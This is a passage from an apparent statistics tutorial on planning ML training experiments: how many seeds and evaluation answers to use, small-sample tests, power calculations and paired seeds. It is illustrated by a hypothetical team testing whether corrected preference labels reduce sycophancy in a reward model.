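The best design uses more answers per run when training takes more compute or the answers are noisier, and more runs when results differ more between seeds. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) derives the same rule for group therapy, where each new group has its own cost and patients in the same group tend to have similar outcomes.

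At 0.001 GPU-hours per answer, the team's 2,000 answers take 2 of the 10 GPU-hours each run uses, leaving 8 for training. The best number of answers per run is therefore √[(8/0.001) × (2,400/7.8)], or about 1,570. The results for the whole budget show that the exact number matters little.

| Answers per run | GPU-hours per run | Runs per condition | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
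| 500 | 8.5 | 14 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 13 | 1.25 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 12 | 1.22 |
| 4,000 | 12 | 10 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 6 | 1.64 |

The team keeps its 2,000 answers because cutting to 1,570 would not free enough compute for another run in each condition. The true optimum is somewhat lower than 1,570, since the 2,400 in the calculation also includes differences between prompts, which cancel in the comparison.

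The best number of answers ranges from about 600 to 2,800 across the pilot's 95% interval for the run-to-run standard deviation. Candel and van Breukelen would plan for the worst plausible case, which here is the highest seed variance, and so would use 600 answers. Using 2,000 throughout is a reasonable compromise, because within that interval it raises the variance by at most about 11% over the best choice for the same money.

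### Variance components in a real experiment

Reveron-Fonseca (*Memory or a Clock?*, 2026) measured these components for small agents that search for a red ball in a grid world, XLand-MiniGrid. He or she compared a network with memory (an LSTM) to one without (an MLP), using the same 30 seeds for both. Each trained agent played 64 test maps, then replayed them three times with the same weights but newly sampled actions. This repetition separates evaluation noise from real differences between runs. The 60 runs took about 6.5 hours on one laptop.

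When each episode was scored as 0 or 1, the variance components of the MLP's success were 0.0032 for seed, 0.0911 for map, 0.0184 for seed-by-map and 0.1313 for evaluation. The evaluation component is 41 times the seed component, but each run's score averages it over 64 maps. The variance between run scores is therefore 0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64, or about 0.0055. Evaluation noise makes up 37% of that variance, compared with 25% for the gap between the two networks.

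Reveron-Fonseca calculates that detecting a true 10-point gap in final success with 80% power takes 11 paired seeds. Playing each map three times instead of once only reduces that to 9. Even with unlimited replays, the experiment would need about 8 seeds, because replaying maps cannot remove the differences between training runs.

By contrast, evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in a yes/no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task, which required a success rate of at least 75% at two consecutive checks during training. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved checkpoints, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. A run near the threshold can pass or fail by chance, and the verdict doesn't record how close it was. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task takes 93 seeds, or 46 if each is evaluated three times.

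The figures of 11 and 93 exaggerate how many extra runs the verdict needs, because a 10-point gap means something different on each measure. In this experiment the LSTM led by 25 points in final success and by 87 points in acquisition (26 runs out of 30 against none). An effect that moves many runs across the threshold can be easy to see in the verdicts, but a smaller effect may move hardly any, so the invented team should compare percentages of sycophantic answers instead of labeling each run "sycophantic" or "not sycophantic".

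The map component of the variance cancels when both networks play the same maps, but it still matters if the claim is about new maps. To estimate the gap between the networks to within 5 points, Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 seeds if the claim covers only the 64 test maps and 178 if it covers maps in general. No number of seeds would be enough to estimate the MLP's own success rate on new maps that precisely, because 64 maps are too few.

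The team can use the method in its pilot. Scoring all six models a second time with newly sampled answers would take 12 GPU-hours, and half the average squared difference between a model's two scores would estimate the answer noise directly.

### Analysing a small number of seeds

The simplest analysis averages the results within each run and applies a two-sample t-test to the averages. The team would enter 24 numbers, not 48,000, and have 22 degrees of freedom. The test works with as few as two runs per condition, but the difference must then exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant, which is 13 points in the example. With 12 runs per condition, it must exceed 2.07 standard errors, or about 2.5 points.

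The t-test is least reliable when a few runs collapse, because the averages are then far from normally distributed. It also gives a run with 200 valid answers the same weight as a run with 2,000. And because averaging discards the results for individual prompts, the conclusion applies only to the prompts that were tested.

A *mixed model* fits the full equation to the individual answers, so it can handle missing answers and estimate each variance component. When every run answers the same prompts equally often and the estimated seed variance is above zero, it gives the same test of the condition as the t-test. In other cases, its standard p-values assume many seeds. *Cluster randomised trials*, which assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment, have the same structure, with clinics corresponding to runs and patients to answers. Medical statisticians have therefore studied how mixed models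 perform with few clusters.

In simulations with six clusters in total, *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found false positive rates of 8.4% and 8.6% for mixed models without a small-sample correction. Generalised estimating equations, another common method for clustered data, reached 18.5%.

The usual corrections reduce the degrees of freedom. The Satterthwaite method estimates them from the data. The Kenward-Roger method uses the same degrees of freedom for a test of a single effect, but it also enlarges the standard error, which makes it more conservative, as *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model* explains.

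Neither correction is reliable with very few clusters. In simulations in *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes*, both improved the confidence intervals in trials with four clusters, but the intervals still contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In some designs with ten or fewer clusters, Kenward-Roger cut false positives almost to zero and lost power as a result. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* compared several approaches and found none that kept the false positive rate at 5% in every case. Likelihood-ratio tests produced too many false positives, especially when each cluster had many observations, as in the team's data.

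*Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* reviews simulations that suggest rough minimums for the number of clusters. A weighted analysis of cluster averages controlled false positives best with at least six clusters per arm, while a mixed model with the Kenward-Roger correction performed well with at least 14. With 12 runs per condition, the team should base its conclusion on run averages and use a mixed model only to estimate the variance components.

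Another option is the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed in *The MultiBERTs* to compare sets of pretrained models. It resamples the observed seeds and the test items with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The spread of the recalculated differences estimates the uncertainty from both sources without assuming normal distributions.

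Sellam and colleagues used resampling to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, an early language model. Both methods trained the model on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, one from the start of pretraining and the other only in a short extra phase at the end. They tested 25 models of each kind on 60 occupations. Full pretraining on the altered text appeared to reduce bias more. Resampling only the seeds gave p = .005, resampling only the occupations gave p = .053, and resampling both gave p = .132. The evidence for a difference was therefore strong for those 60 occupations but weak for occupations in general.

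The Multi-Bootstrap's mathematical guarantee requires many seeds as well as many test items. With few seeds, the resampled averages vary too little, for the same reason that dividing by n instead of n − 1 understates a standard deviation. Under a normal approximation, the method's false positive rate is about 7% with 12 runs per condition and 18% with three. If the corrected labels had no effect, the differences from three paired seeds would still all point the same way in one experiment out of four. Every resample of the seeds would then show a difference in that direction, and the p-value would be zero unless the test items added enough noise.

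### What the seeds stand for

All of these methods generalise from the observed seeds to other seeds, but not to changes in anything that every run shares. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which language models grade pieces of writing. When one model graded the same texts five times with one prompt, reliability was .91 to .94, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single grading was .74 when the calculation also counted disagreement between equally acceptable prompts and models. Grading five times with the same prompt and model raised it only to .78, while four gradings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to .88.

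Suppose that n runs share one source of variation, with variance F, and differ in everything else, with variance W. The variance of their mean is F + W/n. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below F. The team also can't detect this problem from the spread among the runs, because that spread reflects only W.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) expresses this floor in terms of ρ = F/(F + W), the correlation between runs that share a source of variation. Even an unlimited number of such runs is equivalent to only 1/ρ runs in which everything varies. In the paper's tests on five tasks, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights were never equivalent to more than about two fully independent runs. Varying everything except the *hyperparameters* (settings such as the learning rate) was equivalent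 to between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task, and took no extra compute.

The team's runs share a base checkpoint. If that checkpoint makes every run more sycophantic, it shifts both conditions equally, so this part of F cancels in the comparison. Any difference in how strongly corrected labels affect models from different checkpoints remains. The earlier 89.9% figure is the share of variance in the scores due to pretraining seeds, and the variance of an effect could be much smaller.

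Research on reward models gives a specific reason to expect some dependence on the checkpoint. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the seed, and trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one reward model picked the best of several answers, those with the same pretraining seed rated its choice more highly than those with other pretraining seeds did, so models from one checkpoint evidently share some of their errors. If the team's checkpoint tends to produce reward models that overrate flattery, correcting the labels may fix more than it would with another checkpoint.

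The team's single set of corrected labels is also a shared source of variation. Its effect does not cancel when the conditions are compared, because only one condition uses it. Other raters with the same instructions would have changed different labels, and the resulting models might have been more or less sycophantic. The 12 runs trained on this set therefore sample the relabelling intervention only once.

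Suppose the true effect varied between label sets with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one set and 12 runs per condition, the variance of the estimated effect would be 1.5 from the runs plus 4 from the labels. The standard error would be 2.3 points, rather than the 1.2 expected from the runs alone, and adding runs could never bring it below 2. Dividing the 12 corrected runs equally among three independently corrected sets would reduce the standard error to 1.7 without any more training, though raters would have to correct two more sets.

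Three label sets would still be too few to show how much relabelling varies. In Kishore's example, a variance estimated from three models had a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.14. The alternative is to treat the label set as fixed and narrow the claim. An experiment with one set can show that these corrections reduced sycophancy in models trained from this checkpoint, but not that rechecking labels generally does so.

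### The objection to varying only the seed

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that even comparisons with many seeds can mislead. A training method produces a family of models, one for every combination of hyperparameters, and models that differ only in their seed are "a small biased slice of the family". Bethard therefore recommends varying all the hyperparameters to compare two methods. To compare the best model each method can produce, he recommends choosing the best seed in the same way as the best learning rate. Of 85 language-processing papers he checked, 24 compared methods by varying only the seed.

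The size of the problem depends on how much the hyperparameters would otherwise vary. In *DECoVaC*, Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019) fitted a mixed model to 9,000 training runs of image classifiers and found that hyperparameters contributed 58 times as much variance as seeds. But they drew the settings at random, in one case from learning rates differing by up to a factor of 1,000. Bouthillier and colleagues instead repeated the kind of search researchers use to find good settings, and the choice of hyperparameters then added only about as much variance as the initial weights did.

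Bethard's argument also applies mainly to claims about which method is better. The invented team wants to know how changing the labels affects the model under a recipe it already uses. That recipe includes the hyperparameters, and the seed represents what the recipe leaves to chance. Bethard accepts varying only the seed when nothing else can vary, or to measure how sensitive a method is to its seed. The team's experiment is close to the first exception, as long as the team limits its conclusion to the recipe it tested.

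The objection still partly holds if the team tuned its learning rate on the original labels, because that setting may suit them better than the corrected ones. The resulting bias would affect every run, so adding seeds would only make the estimate of the biased difference more precise. The team could tune both conditions with equal effort before the experiment, or train some runs of each condition at a second plausible learning rate and check whether the effect persists.

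## Calculating how many runs are needed

The team estimated from the pilot that the run-to-run standard deviation is 3 points, and it wants to detect effects of 4 points or more. These two numbers, together with a significance threshold and a target power, determine how many runs the experiment needs.

### The two-arm formula

Let σ be the run-to-run standard deviation, δ the true effect and n the number of runs per condition. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The experiment has 80% power when δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 of these standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre:

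δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × [(z_α + z_β) × σ/δ]².

Here z_α is the value for significance, 1.96 for a two-sided test at 0.05 (one that looks for a change in either direction), and z_β is the value for power, 0.84 for 80%. The formula starts with a 2 because both averages contribute error. Only the ratio of noise to effect matters, so detecting a 4-point effect with 3 points of noise requires as many runs as detecting a 0.4-point effect with 0.3 points of noise. Raising power to 90% raises z_β to 1.28, and using a stricter significance threshold, as a team needs to when it runs many tests, raises z_α.

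For the team, n = 2 × (2.8 × 3/4)² = 8.8, or 9 runs per condition.

Nine runs per condition is one too few. The 1.96 threshold is correct only if σ is known, but here σ has to be estimated from the runs, which raises the t-test's threshold to 2.12 standard errors. An exact calculation with the t distribution gives 76% power for 9 runs and 80% for 10. A shortcut is to add z_α²/4, which is about 1, before rounding up.

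Ten runs per condition use 200 of the team's 240 GPU-hours. Six of these 20 runs already exist from the pilot, so the team has 14 left to train. It should split the 20 runs evenly between the two conditions, because the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. Leaving the original labels at 6 runs and training 14 on corrected labels would give only as much precision as 8.4 runs per condition.

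Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, applies the same formula to a run-to-run standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also use the formula to estimate that detecting their largest effect would take about 11 seeds per arm.

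Verma warns that σ must be the spread between separate runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of a finite test set. If the team mistakenly used the 1.1 points of sampling error from 2,000 answers, the formula would give 3 runs per condition, and the experiment's real power would be about 24%.

A less noisy recipe needs fewer runs, since n is proportional to σ². Verma reports that a recipe with weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the standard deviation of the uncompressed one, which cut the seeds needed from 56 to about 7. But a difference this large can arise by chance in a small pilot. If two recipes are equally noisy and each has three runs, one standard deviation will be at least three times the other in one comparison out of five.

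### What each added run buys

Reversing the calculation gives the minimum detectable effect for any number of runs. The figures below assume 80% power, a 0.05 threshold and a true standard deviation of 3 points.

| Runs per condition | Cost (GPU-hours) | t-test threshold (standard errors) | Minimum detectable effect by the simple formula (points) | Minimum detectable effect by the exact calculation (points) |
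|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 4.30 | 8.4 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.78 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 80 | 2.45 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.31 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 120 | 2.23 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 160 | 2.14 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 2.10 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 240 | 2.07 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.02 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

A third run in each condition lowers the standard error by only 18%, but it lowers the minimum detectable effect by 46%, mostly because it improves the estimate of the noise, σ. With two runs per condition, that estimate has 2 degrees of freedom and can easily be far too small, so the t-test requires a difference of 4.3 standard errors to reject the null hypothesis. By five or six runs per condition, the threshold is already close to 1.96, and further runs help mainly by lowering the standard error, which shrinks as 1/√n. Going from 10 runs to 20 doubles the compute and lowers the minimum detectable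 effect by 31%.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows the same pattern in real training runs. With 20 seeds in each of 8 environments, the average width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% at 2 seeds to 40% at 3 and 22% at 5. *CRAX* concludes that seeds past the fifth add little on most tasks. That may be true of the interval's width, but it is poor advice for anyone who needs to detect an effect of a particular size. With five runs per condition, the invented team could detect effects no smaller than 6.1 points, and it needs to detect 4.

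The minimum detectable effect is a true effect, and it is larger than the smallest observed difference that would be significant. With 12 runs per condition, an observed difference of 2.6 points is significant, but if the true effect were 2.6 points, the team would detect it only about half the time. Verma's guide to reporting uses seed counts from the power formula to rate *observed* gains, which blurs this distinction. Under its ratings, a 3-point gain is defensible with at least 44 seeds per arm, although an observed gain of that size would be significant with about 23.

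### Choosing the smallest effect worth finding

The target matters as much as the noise, since n is inversely proportional to δ². Halving the target from 4 points to 2 would raise the number of runs needed per condition from 10 to 37, about three times the team's budget.

The target should come from the decision the experiment will inform. The team has to decide whether to pay raters to recheck the rest of its labels and all future batches. About 40% of the model's answers are now sycophantic, so a 4-point drop would remove one sycophantic answer in ten. The team judges that a smaller drop would not justify the raters' time, and it would then look for another remedy. A team with cheaper raters, or with a product in which flattery does more harm, could reasonably choose 2 points.

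Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, similarly advises planning for the smallest improvement you would care about and using the pilot to estimate the noise. Verma suggests starting from the budget instead and choosing an effect that can be detected with the number of seeds it allows. This is a sensible way to find out whether an experiment is worth running, but not to decide which effects matter. If the team had enough compute for only five runs per condition, it should conclude that the experiment will probably miss a 4-point effect, rather than raise its target to 6.1 points.

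Fixing a target in advance can also prevent researchers from making too much of a small difference. Before training the agents for the second part of the grid-world study, Reveron-Fonseca decided to credit the LSTM's success to its memory only if its lead was statistically significant and at least 15 percentage points. On new maps, the LSTM was only 3.3 points ahead of a memory-free network of the same size that received the time step as an input.

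It is tempting to take the target from a pilot that compares both conditions, by plugging in the effect it happened to show. Suppose the pilot has m runs per condition, an observed difference d and an estimated standard deviation s. Its t statistic is t = d/(s√(2/m)). Putting d and s into the sample-size formula gives

n = m × (2.8/t)².

When the number of runs is calculated from the effect and variance observed in a pilot, the result depends only on the pilot's size and t statistic, so it restates the pilot's p-value as a number of runs. The calculation doesn't account for which effects would matter. It also tends to give too few runs for the experiments that go ahead, because teams are more likely to continue after a pilot that exaggerated the effect.

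In their well-known tutorial *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) make the mistake of using a pilot's estimate as the effect to detect. They compared two variants of a reinforcement learning algorithm on a simulated running robot. In the pilot, five runs of each variant gave a difference of 1,382 points of reward (p = .1). They used that figure to calculate that they needed ten runs of each. With ten runs the difference was significant (p = .0037), so the guess did no harm. But the pilot's 95% interval was about −360 to 3,130. If the true effect had been half the pilot's estimate, they would have needed about four times as many runs.

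### Allowing for a lucky pilot

The pilot's standard deviation is safer to use than its effect, but it is uncertain too. Colas and colleagues gave an example with a true standard deviation of 1 and an effect of 0.9. With the correct standard deviation, a one-sided test needed 17 runs per arm. If a five-run pilot estimated the standard deviation at 0.6, the same calculation gave 7. About one five-run pilot in six would produce an estimate that low, and the resulting experiment would have about 48% power when its designers believed they had 80%.

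Colas and colleagues recommend doing a pilot of at least 20 runs, and then more runs than the calculated number. Twenty pilot runs would take the invented team 200 GPU-hours. A precaution that takes less compute is to plan with an upper limit for the noise. An 80% upper limit, for example, is calculated so that it exceeds the true standard deviation in 80% of pilots. The same chi-square calculation that gave the pilot's 95% interval gives the team an 80% upper limit of √(46/2.34), or 4.4 points.

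| Noise assumed in the plan | Standard deviation (points) | Runs per condition to detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot estimate | 3.0 | 10 |
| 50% upper limit | 3.3 | 12 |
| 80% upper limit | 4.4 | 21 |
| Top of the 95% interval | 7.4 | 55 |

Even the 50% limit is above the pilot estimate, because a standard deviation estimated from six runs is more often too low than too high. Planning for that limit takes 12 runs per condition, so the team decides to use all 24 runs in its budget. If the true standard deviation is 3, this gives 88% power to detect a 4-point effect. If it is 4.4, the power falls to 56% and the minimum detectable effect is 5.3 points. The team doesn't have enough compute to guard against the higher standard deviation, but it can include the results for both cases in the plan.

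### Power by simulation

The formula assumes roughly normal scores. Training that occasionally collapses produces skewed or two-peaked scores. In that case, simulating the experiment is easier than finding the right equation. The team writes down a plausible distribution of scores for each condition, with the target effect built in, then draws n scores from each and applies the test it plans to use. It repeats the draw and the test several thousand times, and the share of significant results estimates the power. The simulation takes seconds on a laptop and requires no training runs.

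Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, used this method after an inconclusive experiment. They train vision models on difficult computer-generated scenes, then search for the scene on which each trained model does worst. In one task, the model estimates which way each point on a surface faces. Four of the five runs of their training method had worst-case errors between 19 and 28 degrees, but the fifth reached 44. Because of that one run, their training method did not differ significantly from three of its four competitors, even though it had the best average.

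To estimate the statistical power of five seeds, they divided each method's five scores by their geometric mean, which left only the relative spread. Each simulated experiment drew n of these values with replacement for their method and n for a competitor, multiplied the competitor's values by 1.5 and applied a rank test. Over 4,000 repetitions, the average power across the four competitors was 0.33 with 5 seeds, 0.69 with 10 and 0.84 with 15. They then trained 15 seeds of their method and found significant differences from all four competitors (largest p = .002).

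The factor of 1.5 was not independent of the results, since the competitors' average errors in the first experiment were already 1.4 to 1.9 times as large. A simulation based on five runs also can't include outcomes that didn't occur in those runs. In the replication, 2 of the 15 seeds had errors above 40 degrees. If that is the true rate, five seeds would include no such failure about half the time, and a simulation based on them would then have greatly overestimated the power.

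How much skew matters depends on the test. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) reports the following power for 10 runs per arm and an effect of one standard deviation.

| Shape of the scores | t-test | Mann–Whitney rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56% | 51% |
| Two equal peaks | 54% | 47% |
| Skewed (log-normal) | 66% | 77% |

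Two peaks hardly affected the t-test once the standard deviation was right. The greater danger is that a small pilot misses one of the peaks and so gets the standard deviation wrong. Suppose that one in ten of the team's runs collapsed and scored 20 points higher than the others. The standard deviation over all runs would be 6.7 points, and the formula would give about 45 runs per condition. More than half of six-run pilots would contain no collapsed runs, and the formula would then give only about 10.

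### The smallest p-value a test can give

Some tests count arrangements of the data instead of assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. With very few runs, there may be too few arrangements for any result to be significant.

The *sign-flip test* applies when each seed is used in both conditions, giving one difference per seed. If the change has no effect and the differences are symmetric around zero, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test calculates the average difference under every combination of plus and minus signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. *Multiple testing* (2026) traces the method to Ronald Fisher, who applied it in 1935 to 15 pairs of measurements collected by Charles Darwin. Fifteen pairs allow 32,768 sign combinations, but five pairs allow only 32. If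 all five differences have the same sign, only the observed combination and its reverse give an average that far from zero, so p = 2/32, or .0625, however large the effect is.

For separate groups, the permutation test used on the Greek models has the same kind of limit. With three runs in each group, there are 20 ways to divide the runs between the groups, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or .10. This limit also applies to a *rank test*, such as Mann–Whitney, which is a permutation test on the runs' ranks instead of their scores.

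| Runs per condition | Smallest p, sign-flip test on pairs | Smallest p, rank or permutation test on separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | .50 | .33 |
| 3 | .25 | .10 |
| 4 | .125 | .029 |
| 5 | .0625 | .008 |
| 6 | .031 | .002 |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a DPO pilot that hit this limit with three paired seeds. The differences (0.035, 0.033 and 0.002) all favoured the same side, but the sign-flip test gave p = .25, the lowest value it can give with three pairs.

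In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) recommends claiming an improvement only if a bootstrap interval excludes zero and a sign-flip test gives p < .05. Du tried six modifications to image and text classifiers with three paired seeds and found average gains of about 0.6 to 1.8 points. The bootstrap interval excluded zero for five of the six, but none passed the sign-flip test, which Du presents as a useful guard against overclaiming. However, the test can't reach p < .05 with three seeds, however large the gain, so failing it is not evidence that a modification doesn't work. Du expects the protocol to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but it needs at least six, because the smallest p-value possible with five pairs is .0625.

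An experiment that gets past the limit can still lack adequate power. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, first described the smallest p-value its eight-case test could produce as a matter of power, then corrected this to resolution. Its sign test, which counts wins and losses but ignores their size, needs at least six wins and no losses to reach significance. With eight cases, a single loss pushes p above .05. The test's real false positive rate is therefore 0.8% rather than the nominal 5%, and its power is lower as a result.

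A p-value at its minimum is also a poor measure of the size of an effect. In 13 of Nugent and Deng's 16 comparisons, all five seeds of their method beat all five of the competitor's. Each of these comparisons gave p = .0079, although the competitors' average errors ranged from 1.5 to 3.7 times those of the new method.

### Choosing between the tests

A t-test can give a small p-value with three runs per condition because it assumes the results follow a bell curve, whereas the exact tests count arrangements of the results. For Du's largest text-classification gain, an unpaired t-test gave p = .003 and the sign-flip test gave p = .24. Three runs are too few to check whether the bell-curve assumption is reasonable.

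Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed runs, are the worst choice for small samples, although they seem to avoid both problems. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues compared a program with itself, using five seeds for each side. Both methods wrongly indicated a difference, with p = .031 from a t-test and a bootstrap interval from 259 to 1,564. To estimate how often such false positives occur, they took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly split random selections of them into two equal groups. With five runs per group, the false positive rate was slightly above 5% for the t-test and about 10% for the bootstrap. They advised against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and in 2019 raised that threshold to 50. Krishnamachari recommends the bootstrap as a default, but prefers t-based intervals below about eight runs.

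Based on their 2019 simulations, Colas and colleagues also warned against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but that warning probably reflects a fault in their code. Their permutation test detected an effect of half a standard deviation 30% of the time with two runs per arm and 12% of the time with three, although a correct test can't reach p = .05 with either number of runs. Those rates are close to 1/3 and 1/10, the chances that the real arrangement is the most extreme one when there is no effect. The program seems to have left the real arrangement out of its count, and so returned a p-value of zero whenever that arrangement was the most extreme. A permutation test that includes it doesn't have this problem.

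Krishnamachari prefers rank tests to t-tests for computing experiments, and they can be much more powerful when scores are skewed. But the Mann–Whitney test checks whether a run from one condition tends to score higher than a run from the other, and the condition that tends to score higher may not have the higher average. If corrected labels mainly prevented a rare collapse, the average could change by several points while most ranks stayed mixed. The test is also unreliable when the two conditions have differently shaped distributions. In Colas and colleagues' simulations comparing a skewed distribution with a symmetric one, its false positive rate kept rising as they added runs.

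Colas and colleagues recommend *Welch's t-test*, which does not assume equal noise in the two conditions. With equal numbers of runs, it gives the same t statistic as the ordinary test and only adjusts the degrees of freedom, so it loses almost no power at 12 runs per condition but a good deal at two or three. Its false positive rate reached about 10% when only one condition had skewed scores. Colas and colleagues suggest a significance threshold of .01 when in doubt, but the team would then need 15 runs per condition to detect a 4-point difference.

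The team chooses Welch's test on its 24 run averages, at a significance level of .05, because it tests for an average effect and the pilot showed no sign of collapse. The team will also run a permutation test on the same difference in averages. With 12 runs per condition there are 2.7 million possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is far below .05, and the team only needs to sample several thousand arrangements at random. If the two tests disagree noticeably, the likely cause is one or two extreme runs, which will be visible in the plot of individual runs.

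## Sharing seeds and data order across conditions

The team plans 12 runs per condition. It could give each of the 24 runs a different seed, or it could use 12 seeds twice each, once with the original labels and once with the corrected labels. In the second design, called *paired seeds*, the team subtracts one score from the other within each seed and analyses the 12 differences. If a seed makes the model unusually sycophantic under both sets of labels, the subtraction removes that shift. Both designs use the same amount of training compute.

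Sharing seeds across conditions comes from simulation research, where it is called *common random numbers*. For example, to compare two ways of organising a bank queue, researchers simulate both with the same random sequence of customers, so that neither gets easier customers by chance. The method only works if each random number is used for the same purpose in both simulations. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) applies the method to whole training runs.

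### The variance of a paired difference

Let u be the distance of one seed's score from the average in the first condition, and v the same distance in the second. The difference between the two scores then lies u − v from its own average, and

(u − v)² = u² + v² − 2uv.

Averaged over all seeds, u² is the first condition's variance, σ₁², and v² is the second's, σ₂². The average of uv is the covariance, which equals ρσ₁σ₂. The variance of one paired difference is therefore

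σ_D² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

Here ρ is the *seed correlation*, the correlation across seeds between scores in the two conditions. The average difference over n pairs has variance σ_D²/n. With separate seeds, ρ is zero and the last term disappears.

If both conditions have the same standard deviation σ, the difference between two runs that share a seed has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their results. Compared with using separate seeds, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and a negative correlation increases it.

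The team needs [2.8 × σ_D/δ]² pairs, plus about two more because it has to estimate σ_D from the differences. At ρ = 0.5, σ_D is 3 points and the squared term is 4.4, so the team needs 7 pairs to detect a 4-point effect. At ρ = 0, the squared term is 8.8 and the team needs 11 pairs. With separate seeds, it needed 10 runs per condition.

| Design | Standard deviation of a paired difference (points) | Pairs (or runs per condition) to detect 4 points | Cost (GPU-hours) | Minimum detectable effect with 12 (points) |
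|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate seeds | – | 10 | 200 | 3.6 |
| Paired, ρ = 0 | 4.2 | 11 | 220 | 3.8 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.25 | 3.7 | 9 | 180 | 3.3 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.5 | 3.0 | 7 | 140 | 2.7 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.75 | 2.1 | 5 | 100 | 1.9 |

In this example, even perfectly matched training could leave the correlation between two runs at only about 0.87. Sampling the 2,000 test answers contributes up to 1.2 of the run-to-run variance of 9, and two runs do not normally share that part.

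### The lost degrees of freedom

When the correlation is zero, pairing leaves the variance unchanged but widens the confidence interval on average, because n differences give only n − 1 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, while two separate groups of n runs give 2(n − 1). Sharma's statement that pairing loses no efficiency in this case is therefore true only of the variance.

The smaller the experiment, the more correlated paired runs must be for pairing to narrow the confidence interval. With three runs per condition, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way if unpaired and 4.30 if paired. If the two conditions are equally noisy, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between paired runs. The paired interval is therefore narrower only if 4.30 × √(1 − ρ) is less than 2.78, which requires ρ to exceed about 0.58. This threshold falls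 to 0.31 with five pairs, 0.21 with seven and 0.11 with 12.

### Matching two runs

Giving two runs the same seed number does not guarantee that they use the same random choices. If one condition's code draws a single extra random number early on, every later draw from that generator shifts. It is safer to fix each source of randomness separately:

1. Start both runs from the same base checkpoint.
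2. For each seed, generate the adapter's A matrices and the reward-model head once, save them to a file and load that file in both conditions.
3. For each seed, write out the order of the training examples as a list of example numbers, and have both conditions read the list.
4. Keep the two answers to each prompt in fixed positions, and change only the label.
5. Give dropout its own random generator, and reset it at each step to a value computed from the seed and the step number.
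6. Use the same GPU model, batch size and software version, with deterministic arithmetic if the framework offers it.

The fourth step is easy to miss. Many training programs store the preferred answer first and the rejected answer second, so correcting a label swaps the two texts. Each text then gets the dropout pattern meant for the other one. The team can avoid this by storing the answers as A and B, with a label y that is 1 if the rater preferred A and −1 if the rater preferred B. The loss for one comparison is

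ln(1 + exp(−y(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. Correcting a label now changes the sign of y and nothing else.

The team can check that the seeds and data order match by running both conditions for a few steps with the original labels. If the arithmetic is deterministic, the losses should agree to the last digit. When one run switches to the corrected labels, the losses should still agree until the first batch that contains a correction.

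### Adding or deleting examples

Relabelling leaves the number of examples unchanged, but removing or adding examples also disturbs the order of the rest. Most software removes the unwanted examples before shuffling the rest. With the same seed, shuffling seven items generally produces an order unrelated to the one for eight, so the two runs no longer share a data order.

Removing the example after the shuffle is better, but later examples still move up one place. Suppose eight examples go into batches of two, and the team deletes example 7.

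| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 5, 2 | 7, 1 | 8, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Example 7 deleted, gap closed | 5, 2 | 1, 8 | 3, 6 | 4 |
| Example 7 deleted, gap kept | 5, 2 | –, 1 | 8, 3 | 6, 4 |

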